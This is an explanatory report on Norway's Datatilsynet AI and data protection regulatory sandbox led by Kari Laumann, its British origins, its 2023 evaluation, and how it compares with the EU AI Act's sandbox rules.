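# Kari Laumann and Norway's data protection sandbox as a model for the EU AI Act's regulatory sandboxes

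## How does the Norwegian sandbox work, and what did it take from the UK?

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator works with selected organisations for a limited time to settle how the law applies to a new product. The idea comes from finance, where regulators in several countries let firms test new services on a small number of customers under close supervision. In 2021, Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, opened a sandbox for artificial intelligence (AI), which gives free guidance to companies and public bodies whose AI systems use personal data. The guidance mainly concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which also applies in Norway. The EU's AI Act has since required every member state to have an AI sandbox, and researchers now study Norway's for lessons.

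Kari Laumann led the work to build the sandbox. From 2006 to 2013 she was at the Norwegian Board of Technology, where she advised the Norwegian parliament on technology. She also spent two years in Bangkok in charge of privacy for the Asian business of Telenor, the Norwegian telecoms group. At Datatilsynet she led the work on a 2018 report on AI and privacy, according to W@'s short biography, *Kari Laumann*. She took on the sandbox in 2020. She was later acting head of the department for research, analysis and politics, according to her OECD profile, *Kari Laumann*. By June 2024 she was head of the Technology and Analysis division, according to the conference listing *Ms. Kari Laumann*.

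In *Hvorfor en sandkasse om personvern og KI?*, a talk to public-sector colleagues in November 2020, Laumann (2020) defined a sandbox as a controlled test environment for organisations that want to experiment under the authorities' supervision. Datatilsynet provides no test platform or technical infrastructure, however, and participants mostly test their legal reasoning. They get no exemption from the GDPR. *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens*, by the consultants Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen (2023), explains that the authority cannot waive the rules for anyone. Datatilsynet says only that it does not intend to take corrective measures against an organisation during its stay. It approves nothing, and the participant remains responsible for following the law.

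### Origins and money

Officials told Paul and Åm (*From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, 2025) that Datatilsynet had started lobbying for a sandbox some years before the government announced one. They attributed this partly to a field trip to England and talks with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. The government took up the idea in its national AI strategy of January 2020. It hoped that companies would understand the rules better and get from testing to market sooner, and that the authorities would spot risks early enough to write guidance on them. Before the first call for applications, Datatilsynet collected advice from some fifty organisations, including, according to Laumann, hospitals, banks, trade unions, the police and the ICO.

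The scheme received NOK 3 million in 2020 from the ministry responsible for local government. In Tech Brew's *To regulate AI, try playing in a sandbox*, Laumann said it would cost NOK 9 million (about $1.1 million) in 2021, for salaries, administration, marketing and communications. The local government ministry paid NOK 4 million of that, and the ministries for labour, health, education, trade and transport paid NOK 1 million each. The total for 2022 was NOK 9.2 million.

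The government originally set up the scheme for two years. From 2023 it made the funding permanent and widened the mandate to privacy-friendly innovation and digitalisation in general, so projects no longer have to involve AI. In practice, AI has remained prominent. Generative AI was a common theme among the four projects Datatilsynet picked in December 2023, although no one had planned it, according to DataGuidance's *Norway*.

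### From application to published report

While the sandbox was limited to AI, a project had to meet four conditions. It had to use or relate to AI, it had to benefit individuals or society, the applicant had to stand to benefit from taking part, and Datatilsynet had to be the competent supervisor. Datatilsynet also looked for projects that raised unsettled legal questions whose answers others could use, and it wanted a mix of public and private bodies, large and small.

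Staff from several disciplines interview every applicant. An outside reference group helps judge the benefit to society. Its members come from Innovation Norway (the state's business development agency), the Norwegian Computing Center, the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud and Tekna, a union for graduates in science and technology. Datatilsynet's management makes the final choice.

Twenty-five organisations, fourteen private and eleven public, applied for the four places in the first round, which had a deadline in January 2021. Work began in March, and each project stayed in the sandbox for three to six months. Age Labs, a start-up, wanted to find early signs of disease in biobank samples. A group of public bodies in education wanted to analyse pupils' activity in digital teaching tools. The welfare agency, NAV, wanted to predict in week 17 of a person's sick leave whether they would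 be back at work by week 26, so that its advisers could drop needless meetings. The fourth participant was Secure Practice, an information security start-up.

Later rounds drew fewer applicants: 21 in September 2021, 11 in March 2022 and six in February 2023. Datatilsynet attributed this to lighter marketing and, in 2022, to a clearer description of the projects it wanted. Many early applicants had mainly asked whether they had a legal basis for using their data, which was not what the authority most wanted to explore. The number may therefore have fallen partly because applicants were better informed, though a broad mix of projects is harder to assemble from only six applications.

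After a participant is admitted, it works with Datatilsynet to write a project plan that sets out the questions and how they will work on them. They then hold three to five workshops. An official told Paul and Åm that each project normally gets a manager, who spends about half their working time on it, and two colleagues, who may be lawyers, technologists or social scientists. This team may help with a data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis required by the GDPR before high-risk uses of personal data, or propose technical and legal ways around a problem. Laumann also planned informal inspections to show participants what a real one might involve. The team starts writing the final report during the workshops, and the reference group takes part in approving it before Datatilsynet publishes it.

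Secure Practice is a good example of how specific the questions get. The company wanted to sell a service that profiles a client's employees by the security risk they pose and adapts their training to match. Tech Brew described the plan for its four workshops in spring 2021:

1. What data may the clients collect about their employees?
2. What follows from Secure Practice's role as a data processor, a company that handles personal data on someone else's behalf?
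3. What are the risks to the employees? Here the company and the regulator were to carry out the impact assessment.
4. How should the company explain the collected data to the clients, and to the employees themselves?

A Datatilsynet lawyer assigned to the project helped the company prepare between workshops. All four participants in the round also attended two joint workshops, one on anonymisation and one on machine learning. According to slides published by the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, Digdir, the team looked for a legal basis in the Working Environment Act, the Norwegian regulation on employers' access to email, and the GDPR's clause on legitimate interests. That clause lets an organisation use personal data without consent, unless the interests of the people concerned weigh more.

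While it waited for answers from the sandbox, Secure Practice built a simpler version of the tool that did no profiling, so that it could extend the product quickly once it knew the limits. The company expected to be done in September 2021. Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects* dates the report on the company's project 8 March 2022, so other firms with the same problem had to wait about half a year longer.

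A sandbox project can also leave a participant less keen on its own idea. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) brought Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software, to the sandbox. It mapped 15 typical administrative processes, chose three uses to examine (gathering information, writing meeting notes and handling cases by email) and gave 15 employees full access. Copilot could read whatever its user could read, so if a student had emailed to ask for special exam arrangements on health grounds, it received that health information too. Datatilsynet advised the university to map its data and set clear limits on what the assistant was for. Paul and Åm report that NTNU decided against full deployment.

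### Changes since 2024

By the end of 2024 Datatilsynet had run 16 sandbox projects. In 2025 it began taking in projects continuously instead of in rounds, and adopted a new reporting method to get findings out faster and more simply, according to its *Årsrapport for 2025*. The sandbox's only permanent staff member is a full-time coordinator, who borrows lawyers, technologists and others from the rest of the authority. Datatilsynet completed two projects in 2025 and had eight under way at the end of the year.

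Five of those eight were part of a joint initiative with Finanstilsynet, the Financial Supervisory Authority, which has its own sandbox. In Finanstilsynet's *Invitasjon til regulatorisk sandkasse* (2024), the two authorities asked banks for projects on sharing data to fight economic crime, an area where firms felt the rules conflicted. A bank that wants to warn another bank about a suspected fraudster must consider secrecy, money laundering and privacy law, and neither authority oversees all three.

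Finanstilsynet's *Fem søknader til sandkasseprosjekt om datadeling* lists five applications, all of which the authorities accepted. Four reports followed on 18 February 2026, covering payment fraud, misuse of the electronic identity BankID, a channel for tips about insurance fraud, and money laundering. The money-laundering project, by the savings-bank alliance Eika and the consultancy KPMG, concluded that current law gives banks only limited room to share data, as summarised in Datatilsynet's *Information sharing to strengthen anti-money laundering efforts*.

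Datatilsynet used to have the main responsibility for writing the final report. In the BankID project, Stø, the company behind BankID, wrote it under guidance from Datatilsynet and Finanstilsynet, and the insurance body did the same in its project. This presumably saves the regulators time, but it also means that readers get the participant's account of the guidance rather than the regulator's own view.

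### The British model

Much of the working method came from the ICO, according to Stenstadvold and colleagues. The ICO had consulted on a data protection sandbox in 2018 and opened a pilot to applicants in March 2019. All participants were due to leave by September 2020, FF News reported at the time, but the pandemic disrupted that schedule. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021) reports that nine of ten participants finished between June 2020 and March 2021. Norway therefore borrowed the method while its first trial was still running, a year before the ICO published its lessons from the trial.

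The Norwegian sandbox closely resembles the UK's. Both are free and open to organisations of any size, public or private. Like Datatilsynet, the ICO asked for a demonstrable public benefit and a project in a "grey area" of data protection law. It also agreed a tailored plan with each participant, ran workshops, helped with impact assessments and published a report at the end. The ICO accepted ten of 65 applicants and Datatilsynet four of 25, about one in six in both cases.

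Norway's main change to the UK model was to accept only AI projects for the first two years. The ICO accepted any innovative use of personal data, and its first ten participants included Heathrow Airport, with facial recognition for passengers, and NHS Digital, with a system for recording patients' consent to sharing their health data. Datatilsynet also planned shorter stays of three to six months, compared with the ICO's maximum of twelve.

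The ICO went further on legal protection, at least on paper. It gives each participant a statement of "comfort from enforcement" on entry, under which an inadvertent breach of data protection law during development will not immediately lead to regulatory action as long as the organisation keeps cooperating. The organisation must still report a serious data breach within 72 hours, according to the ICO's *What will happen if our application to the Sandbox is successful?*. In the pilot, participants could also ask for a second statement when they left, in which the ICO would confirm that it had seen nothing to suggest the product would break the law, according to Inside Global Tech's *ICO opens beta phase of privacy regulatory sandbox* (2019).

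Datatilsynet's declaration that it does not intend to take corrective measures serves roughly the same purpose as the British entry statement. But Datatilsynet gives no approval of any kind when a project ends, which may matter to a start-up with nervous customers. The ICO told one pilot participant, the financial-crime analytics firm FutureFlow, that its platform appeared likely to process data without breaching the law, and thought this had helped the firm find partners. However, the ICO does not allow anyone to advertise a product as "ICO-approved".

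A British participant needs the ICO's written consent before telling any outsider about its time in the sandbox. Norway's regulator, Datatilsynet, by contrast, wants the results public so that participants gain no head start over competitors, and it shares them through a podcast, a newsletter and seminars as well as the reports.

After the pilot, the ICO dropped fixed cohorts and began admitting organisations as places came free, four years before Datatilsynet did the same. The British scheme, which is still running, helped more than 25 organisations in its first five years, according to the ICO's *Objective 2*, part of its annual report for 2025/26. Zebbingo, which works on AI for children, joined in February 2026, and the ICO published its final report on the Cancer Awareness Trust in March. Since June, the ICO has also been a partner in the government's advisory AI Growth Lab, where it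 is working with the regulators of the legal profession on AI in legal services (ICO, 2026).

The ICO now wants to go beyond guidance. In January it told the government that it wanted a regime that would let businesses test ideas with a time-limited exemption from specific requirements. In July it concluded that such a sandbox was feasible but would need primary legislation, with safeguards for its own independence and for people's rights, according to MLex's *Sandbox to test AI uses is only feasible with new legislation* (2026). One reason for the proposal was that existing sandboxes are of limited help when a company wants to test on live personal data at the edge of what the law allows. Norway's sandbox has the same limit, but the remedy would be harder to adopt there. Now that the UK has left the EU, its parliament can rewrite its data protection law, whereas Norway is bound by the GDPR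 through the European Economic Area and cannot simply suspend parts of it.

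## What has Laumann said about the sandbox, and with whom has Norway compared notes?

Kari Laumann's recorded remarks on the sandbox date from November 2020 to October 2023 and consist of a set of slides, some press quotations and the transcript of a conference panel. Her message hardly changes. She describes the sandbox as a way to work out what the GDPR requires of AI by using real cases, and to publish the answers for everyone else. She does not call it a model for the AI Act in any of these remarks. Other people, mostly researchers, have drawn that comparison.

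### Laumann's statements

In the November 2020 talk, a few months before the first projects started, Laumann said that solutions developed in the sandbox could serve as examples for other companies, that Datatilsynet would learn how AI products work, and that the public would get new services without giving up privacy. She suggested topics such as the right to an explanation, anonymisation and data minimisation (the GDPR principle that an organisation may use only the personal data it needs). She also asked the audience what the sandbox should look into, how Datatilsynet should organise it and what kind of output would be useful to them.

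By May 2021 the first four projects were under way. Laumann told Tech Brew that companies had the regulation and "quite a bit of general guidance, but people are asking for examples". She also stressed the importance of money, saying that the government's guarantee of funding for two and a half years had opened doors.

Laumann explained the scheme abroad in 2022. In April she took part in a session on data protection and innovative technologies at the Privacy Symposium, a conference in Venice, according to the listing *Ms. Kari Laumann*. The programme published by Croatia's data protection agency, AZOP (2022), lists her on a 20 May panel about foresight and technology monitoring. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data, hosted the panel, and the other speakers included officials from the ICO and the French and Spanish data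 protection authorities. In June she recorded a podcast with Samson Esayas, a scholar of technology law.

Datatilsynet also took part in a 2022 workshop with the ICO and members of the European Parliament at the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP) conference. A speaker from Datatilsynet said the authority was having discussions about AI "that we could only dream about having a year ago". Paul and Åm quote the remark without naming the speaker, so it can be attributed to the authority but not to Laumann. Datatilsynet's staff had needed to understand the business, design and communication sides of AI products as well as the technology and the law. Officials later told Paul and Åm that they hoped this knowledge would also improve inspections and enforcement, but gave no example of this happening.

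In December 2022, Laumann said that the sandbox offered few perks and no money. "We basically give advice," she said, as quoted in LaCasse's *Are EU AI Act sandboxes viable without GDPR waivers for experimentation?* She was speaking in an online discussion held by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, with Yordanka Ivanova, who worked on AI policy at the European Commission, and Erlend Andreas Gjære, head of Secure Practice, the security start-up from the first round. IAPP's *How to play in the AI sandbox* (2022) dates the broadcast to 8 December, while the association's news report gives 12 December.

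The AI Act was still a proposal when Laumann said that EU policy, like the sandbox, aimed for innovation in line with European values and fundamental rights. This was the closest she came to linking the sandbox to the Act, and it concerned their aims rather than the Act's rules on sandboxes. Ivanova went a little further, saying that the draft did not require every data protection authority to open a sandbox. She hoped that the more established authorities would lead in developing good practice, which could grow into a common standard. LaCasse does not report that Ivanova singled out Norway.

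The same article gives the case against sandboxes that offer only advice. Alberto Di Felice of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE wanted the Act to protect participants from liability under the GDPR while they experiment, since companies would otherwise have little reason to join. Patrick Grady, a policy analyst, called the Act's sandbox provisions "a sandbag" that added complexity and gave hardly any relief from existing rules. Gjære accepted that showing an unfinished system to a regulator was risky ("You could get shut down"). His company joined because Datatilsynet had been approachable for some years, and he thought the scrutiny improved the product.

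Norway's experience partly supports Gjære. Organisations applied to every round, though in falling numbers, knowing that they would get no exemption. Paul and Åm report that foreign regulators often ask Datatilsynet why any business would join on such terms. At the CPDP workshop, an official suggested that Norwegians' trust in the public sector helps. If so, a country with less such trust may have to offer companies more than advice.

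Laumann returned to Venice for two sessions in April 2023. Her fullest account of the sandbox dates from that October, when she joined a workshop in Kyoto by video link. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, organised the workshop with the Datasphere Initiative, a non-profit that promotes sandboxes for data, as part of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). In the transcript, IGF's *Sandboxes for Data Governance* (2023), she recalls that before the sandbox opened, Norwegian companies asked whether the duty of transparency meant opening the "black box" of a model, what a fair algorithm looks like in practice, and how to minimise data when AI needs so much of it. Europe had few legal precedents on such points, so the sandbox let Datatilsynet study problems that it expected to meet later.

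An audience member asked whether a regulator should wait for a project to end or step in when something important comes up. Laumann replied that the GDPR strictly defines what her authority may do: handle cases, enforce the law and give guidance. She called the sandbox "dialogue-based guidance", in which Datatilsynet makes no decisions.

She did not say what would happen if her staff found a serious breach halfway through a project. Paul and Åm point out that Datatilsynet keeps its power to enforce the law against participants. But one official told them that Datatilsynet was unlikely to take enforcement action over a finished project, because it has too few people for inspections.

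Laumann's latest listed appearance was at the panel *How Can Compliance Sandboxes Help You?* in Venice on 12 June 2024, with Alain Herrmann as guest of honour. The organisers wanted the panel to discuss, among other things, whether sandboxes could be a model for cross-border cooperation.

### Can a few projects help everyone else?

Rashida Richardson, an AI researcher then at Rutgers Law School, told Tech Brew in 2021 that a major problem with sandboxes is that they do not scale. Norway, a rich country with a capable regulator, still turned away most applicants to its first round. Richardson was generally critical of AI sandboxes but thought them worth trying, since no single model of AI regulation will suit every country and policymakers need to see ideas in practice.

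Datatilsynet replies that the published findings help the organisations it cannot take in. Laumann never answered Richardson directly, but in December 2022 she gave the same reasoning: "We tried to help many by helping one." The authority also selects projects on that basis. An official told Paul and Åm that answering questions that matter only to one company is ordinary guidance and does not need a sandbox.

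Some of the findings do apply to other organisations. Simplifai, whose AI assistant sorts and archives correspondence for public bodies, learned that a legal basis for using AI in archiving does not necessarily cover continued training of the algorithm on the same data. Any supplier of a similar tool can use that finding. NTNU's Copilot project deliberately chose tasks that other public bodies also have.

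But a report cannot remove a legal obstacle. Datatilsynet concluded that the welfare agency, NAV, needed a clearer legal basis to train its sick-leave model on people's data. As far as Paul and Åm could establish, nobody had followed this up when they wrote, more than two years after the project. This surprised the officials, given NAV's size and political weight. A start-up that reads the report is unlikely to get further than NAV did.

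Small private companies will also find fewer examples that resemble their own cases. Of the 16 projects up to the end of 2024, nine dealt explicitly with public services or administration and four more touched on them. Officials said they had not intended this. It happened because large public bodies have more staff and experience to put into a project.

Running many more projects would take a lot of staff time. In 2023 Datatilsynet's 68 employees received more than 4,200 new cases and carried out 119 inspections. One official told Paul and Åm that the sandbox takes time away from enforcement and that it is "really hard to prioritize resources". Singapore works on perhaps six to ten sandbox cases a year, and Denise Wong, deputy head of its data protection commission, told the Kyoto workshop that a sandbox "is not a tool for volume". The commission runs separate policy clinics for quick advice.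 That seems a sensible answer to Richardson: a sandbox can settle questions of interpretation that many organisations share, while those that want help with their own system need a quicker service alongside it.

Another member of the Kyoto audience worried that participants might gain an unfair advantage, or get too close to the regulator. Agnė Vaiciukevičiūtė, a Lithuanian deputy minister, said her country requires projects to involve a university and someone from civil society. Norway's main safeguard is that Datatilsynet publishes the results.

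Richardson also said that a sandbox needs a "resourced and empowered regulator", which Europe has and the United States, in Richardson's view, largely lacks. Laumann's remark about funding supports this. Ololade Shyllon, who works on privacy policy in Africa and the Middle East for Meta, made a similar point in Kyoto, saying that many regulators there are still building up their organisations and cannot spare the time. Lorrayne Porciuncula, who heads the Datasphere Initiative, disagreed, arguing that regulators wrongly believe they must be very sophisticated to run a sandbox, when they mostly need permission to work openly with companies and others before they write rules. That may be true of light consultation, but not of projects like Norway's, which tie up several employees for months.

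### Who has learned from whom?

Laumann said in Kyoto that Britain's ICO had been "very generous in sharing their experiences and even documents". Datatilsynet then adapted the material, partly because of cultural differences.

Norway's influence on other countries is harder to establish. Laumann said that many countries in Europe and beyond had contacted Datatilsynet, and that it had shared what it could. She named none of them, and their requests for advice don't show whether they followed it. She also told the workshop that there is no single definition of a sandbox and that each regulator should fit it to its own purposes. The organisers later quoted this remark in the Datasphere Initiative's *Debunking five myths about sandboxes for data*.

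Singapore's scheme looks much like Norway's. A case usually takes three to six months, and the regulator gives guidance and tends to publish a report at the end. But Wong said that much of the work so far had focused on Singapore, and neither Wong nor Laumann suggested that one country had copied the other. Lithuania, like Norway, learned from the British. Vaiciukevičiūtė said that officials had visited the UK and invited British colleagues back, and that the most valuable advice was about what not to do. But Lithuania's scheme is quite different from Norway's. It set aside more than €24 million for companies to test uses of 5G, while Norway's participants get no money.

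Brazil is a more plausible case of Norwegian influence. At the Kyoto workshop, where Laumann was one of the speakers, the ANPD presented a consultation on its own sandbox for AI and data protection, the same combination as Norway's. But Armando Guio, who moderated the panel and had helped the ANPD with its plans, said the governments he works with, especially in Latin America, always tell him to look at Singapore.

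People shaping the EU's AI Act heard about Norway's sandbox while the law was under negotiation, from Datatilsynet at the CPDP workshop and from Laumann at the discussion with Ivanova. The idea of including sandboxes cannot have come from Norway's results, because the Commission's proposal of April 2021 already contained the word "sandbox" 38 times, by Tech Brew's count, and Norway's first projects had started only the month before. Norway's experience could have affected later changes to the text, but the accounts of these meetings don't link any provision to it.

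Paul and Åm report that Datatilsynet's officials, interviewed in 2024, mostly stressed the differences between their own sandbox and those under the AI Act. The officials doubted that regulators would learn as much from AI Act sandboxes if participants got exemptions, and they expected those sandboxes to be more secretive. That secrecy would matter for the reply to Richardson, because the reply depends entirely on publication.

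Norway is also drawing on other countries' work as it prepares its own AI Act sandbox. In *Sandkasser etter KI-forordningen*, a Digdir slide presentation, Schultz lists Lithuania, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as places where work has already been done. The presentation names Datatilsynet and the communications authority, Nkom, as partners.

In May 2026 the EDPS organised a panel on the practical problems of setting up AI Act sandboxes. CPDP's *Sandboxing the AI Sandboxes* lists speakers from Spain's digital ministry, Germany's Federal Network Agency, the University of Bologna and Microsoft, but none from Norway. One conference programme is weak evidence, but the German speaker leads the team preparing her country's AI sandbox at an agency that regulates energy and telecoms networks, and Norway has also given the job to a body other than its data protection authority.

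## How closely does the Norwegian sandbox fit what the AI Act requires?

Datatilsynet already runs its sandbox much as the AI Act expects an authority to. But it works under a different law, supervises hardly any testing and cannot promise anyone protection from fines. It would therefore need new powers before its sandbox could count as Norway's AI Act sandbox.

### What the Act requires

Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act set out the rules for sandboxes. Every member state must ensure that its competent authorities, the bodies it has chosen to apply the Act, set up at least one national AI sandbox. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved it to 2 August 2027. A state may share a sandbox with other states or, under *Article 57*, take part in an existing one.

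The same amendment postponed most duties for high-risk AI, the systems that the Act regulates most strictly without banning them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Under the old timetable, the sandboxes and the duties for stand-alone systems had the same deadline, so a sandbox that opened on the last permitted day would have been too late to help anyone prepare. The gap is now four months, which is still tight because a Norwegian project takes three to six months.

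In an AI Act sandbox, a provider (an organisation that develops an AI system and releases it under its own name) agrees a plan with the authority. The provider then develops, trains and tests the system for a limited time before release, possibly in real-world conditions. If a serious risk can't be reduced enough, the authority can suspend the tests or end the project.

Participants who keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith are safe from administrative fines for breaching the Act. If another regulator took an active part in supervising the project and gave guidance on its own law, participants are safe from fines under that law too. They remain liable for any damage they cause to others.

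At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. On request, it also gives written proof of what the participant completed. Providers can use both documents to show that they comply with the Act. The authority may publish the exit report only if the provider agrees.

Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of five areas: public safety and health, the environment, energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public services. Participants must also show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the data in a separate, protected environment, make no decisions about people based on this processing, and delete the data afterwards. The July amendment did not change this article or the rules on fines and exit reports.

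Datatilsynet cannot offer a permission comparable to the one in Article 59. That article might have helped NAV train its sick-leave model, but it covers only development inside the sandbox. NAV would still have needed a legal basis for using the finished model.

The Commission added detail in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487 of 10 November 2026. Its recitals, the statements of reasons that precede the binding articles, appear in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026). They call for common selection criteria across the EU:

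- the legal or practical obstacle that the project faces
- how much the rest of the sector could learn from it
- its benefit to the public
- how novel the system is
- how mature the proposal is

Authorities may add criteria if they can justify them, and rejected applicants should be able to appeal. Small and medium-sized firms get priority. They and public bodies pay nothing except any exceptional costs, and authorities may charge everyone else the actual cost of the service.

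The recitals also encourage countries to run pilots before they have formally designated their authorities, and to set up joint sandboxes through, for example, a memorandum of understanding. Data protection authorities should take part whenever a project processes personal data, and supervise that processing. A system that has been through a sandbox is not presumed to conform to the Act's requirements, but market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (the independent organisations that certify products) should look favourably on the exit report and use it to speed up their assessment within reason.

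According to Europalov, the AI Act allows sandboxes that deal with other laws. Datatilsynet can therefore keep its own scheme whatever Norway does about the Act.

### The two kinds of sandbox compared

| | Norwegian sandbox | AI Act sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Datatilsynet's task of giving guidance under the GDPR, with funding from the state budget | Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act and the implementing regulation |
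| Aim | To help participants, and others who read the results, follow data protection law | To help providers comply with the AI Act, and other relevant law, before release |
| Who may enter | Organisations under Datatilsynet's supervision, including those that only use AI | Providers and prospective providers, alone or with partners |
| Price | Free | Free for small firms and public bodies; others may have to pay |
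| Method | Workshops and legal analysis, without a test platform | Supervised development and testing, with guidance |
| Protection | Datatilsynet does not intend to take corrective measures during the project | No administrative fines for those who follow the plan and guidance in good faith |
| Output | A public report | An exit report and written proof, public only by agreement |

Norway's method differs less from the AI Act's than it appears to. The Act's recitals call for sandboxes to focus on questions where the law is uncertain, and only encourage authorities to offer test facilities or refer participants to them. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), likewise describes the work mainly as examining new and complex legal questions before a product reaches the market. A country could probably run its AI Act sandbox largely through workshops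 like Norway's, though it would have to be able to supervise tests when a project needs them.

The AI Act's entry rules would exclude some of Datatilsynet's participants. NTNU, for instance, had not developed Copilot, which was already on the market, so it could hardly have entered an AI Act sandbox on its own. The Norwegian scheme is therefore more useful to the many organisations that buy AI instead of building it.

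The protection in Datatilsynet's statement of intent covers all corrective measures. The Act's protection is binding but covers only fines, so the authorities can still order a provider to change a system or stop using it. If Datatilsynet took an active part in an AI Act sandbox, participants who followed its guidance there would also be protected from GDPR fines. This protection is more than Datatilsynet can promise in its own sandbox, and it partly meets what the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked for in 2022.

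Norway's scheme is better at sharing results than the AI Act's sandboxes. Authorities must publish at least a summary of their annual reports on those sandboxes, but a provider can keep its exit report private. Datatilsynet's officials had some reason to expect more secrecy under the Act.

### A hiring tool in both sandboxes

Suppose a small Norwegian company builds a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool learns from an employer's old applications and hiring decisions, then scores each new CV.

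In the Norwegian sandbox, the company could get help with questions like these:

1. May the employer hand over old applications to train the tool, when people sent them only to get a job?
2. Does the company merely process data for the employer, or does it become responsible for them itself when it trains its own model?
3. If recruiters read only the twenty CVs with the highest scores, does the tool in effect reject the other applicants automatically, which the GDPR restricts?
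4. What should the employer tell applicants about the scoring?

The team could also discuss bias. Stenstadvold and colleagues describe a 2022 project with the hospital Ahus in which the team considered whether an algorithm for predicting heart failure might treat some patients unfairly, and suggested measures against discrimination. But Datatilsynet would not test the hiring tool itself.

An AI Act sandbox would start with whether the tool is high-risk, which it almost certainly is, because the Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses. From December 2027 the company would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The authority could advise on how to document the training data, how to measure errors and how a recruiter should be able to overrule a score. It could also supervise a trial with a real employer and real vacancies.

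Some questions involve both regulators. To find out whether the tool marks down applicants from ethnic minorities, the company may have to know their ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as sensitive. The July amendment added Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data would not work. The company would have to control access strictly, not share the data, delete them once it had corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. Article 4a applies outside sandboxes too, but before collecting any data, a start-up would probably want the AI authority and Datatilsynet to agree on what the article means.

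Other parts of the Act would help the company less. A commercial hiring tool does not seem to fall within any of the five areas in Article 59, so the company could not rely on that article to reuse old applications. The exit report would not speed up certification either, because providers of recruitment systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without a notified body. The report would mainly be useful later, if a market surveillance authority inspected the tool.

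Neither sandbox would settle whether the ranking breaks discrimination law unless the body responsible for that law joined the project. The recitals provide for this in AI Act sandboxes. In Norway, the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud sits on Datatilsynet's reference group, which is a less direct role than joining a project.

### The 2023 evaluation

Datatilsynet commissioned the consultancy Agenda Kaupang to evaluate the sandbox. Stenstadvold and colleagues delivered the evaluation in May 2023, after ten projects had been completed. They held 25 interviews or conversations: 13 with outside experts and organisations, six with project participants, four with representatives of the ministries that paid for the scheme, and two with Datatilsynet's staff and managers. They also read project documents and had a technologist and a lawyer review the final reports. They did not assess whether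 the scheme was good value for money.

Of the 63 applications up to then, 41 came from the private sector. Health was the largest field with 19, followed by finance with 11 and welfare with seven.

The participants were very satisfied. One, from a large organisation, said its ambitious project had achieved 80 to 90 percent of its aims. Some thought a law firm could have done part of the legal work, but several said Datatilsynet's assessments carried more weight. One doubted that their organisation would have dared to take the risk without Datatilsynet. Datatilsynet's staff said the whole authority now knew much more about AI and could speak with more confidence about systems such as ChatGPT.

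This is good evidence that participants valued the help, but not that the sandbox led to more or better AI in Norway. The evaluators held only six interviews with participants, all of whom had received free advice, and spoke to just one organisation that could have taken part but had not. They acknowledged that the effect on outsiders was hard to measure.

Their main criticism was that Datatilsynet had limited technical expertise. It knew less about the technology than some participants did, and could not properly advise those who lacked that knowledge. Datatilsynet's own staff agreed that technology deserved more attention. They said a team may assume it must get the law right first, and so miss a technical solution to a problem the law cannot solve. One such solution is federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data.

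Participants and staff also agreed that Datatilsynet took too long to approve final reports. The reports varied in depth, and the lawyer found few references to case law or to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities agree on common interpretations. Outside experts thought the results mostly reached "the congregation", people who already followed Datatilsynet. The sandbox newsletter had 591 subscribers in March 2023, and a podcast episode typically had 600 to 800 listeners.

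The work was also hard on the staff. Case officers who normally carry out inspections had to get used to an advisory role, some lawyers disliked giving advice they were not completely sure of, and some project managers did not want to lead another project. The evaluators recommended permanent, experienced project managers and more technical expertise, from either new staff or outside specialists.

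Most of these problems would be worse in an AI Act sandbox. Lawyers alone cannot assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Slow reports would harm participants more, because a provider may need its exit report as evidence before release. Cautious lawyers would also have more reason to hold back advice, since the authority cannot fine a participant for following it in good faith, even if it is mistaken.

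The fall in applications, however, is weak evidence about demand for AI Act sandboxes, because they offer legal protection that Norway's does not and companies will have new duties to prepare for.

### Scarce resources and uneven practice

The appliedAI Institute, a German research body, argues that AI Act sandboxes need their own resource strategy and interdisciplinary teams that work closely with outside experts. It thinks sandboxes need these experts to have enough capacity, and that involving them makes participants more willing to accept the scheme. The Norwegian evaluation supports this argument on both money and expertise. Because the sandbox had its own grant, Datatilsynet could compensate departments for the project managers it borrowed, although some of their ordinary work still went undone.

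Datatilsynet received NOK 21.2 million for the sandbox from 2020 to 2022 and finished its tenth project around the end of that period, which works out at roughly NOK 2 million per project, including building and publicising the scheme. Supervised testing would presumably cost more. The Act requires member states to provide enough resources, but the recitals let authorities consider their capacity when deciding how many applicants to admit, so a poorly funded sandbox could formally comply while helping very few companies.

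Keeping routine questions out of the sandbox can save resources. CIPL's *Learning from Practice* (2025), a comparison of sandboxes by a privacy think tank, considers when other tools are more appropriate. In Norway, for example, so many applicants asked about the legal basis for using personal data that Datatilsynet and Digital Norway, which helps businesses with digitalisation, made an online course on it.

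Norway's experience offers less guidance on uneven national practice. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) shows that countries are starting from very different positions. The service also reports that Spain's AI authority, AESIA, used what it learned from an early sandbox to publish guidelines on complying with the Act in December 2025. ZEVEDI (2026), a Hessian research centre, reports that Germany's Federal Network Agency, the federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse ran a pilot to find out what such a sandbox would need. Norway has long experience of sandboxes, but it has been slower to adopt the Act and has no experience of applying its rules.

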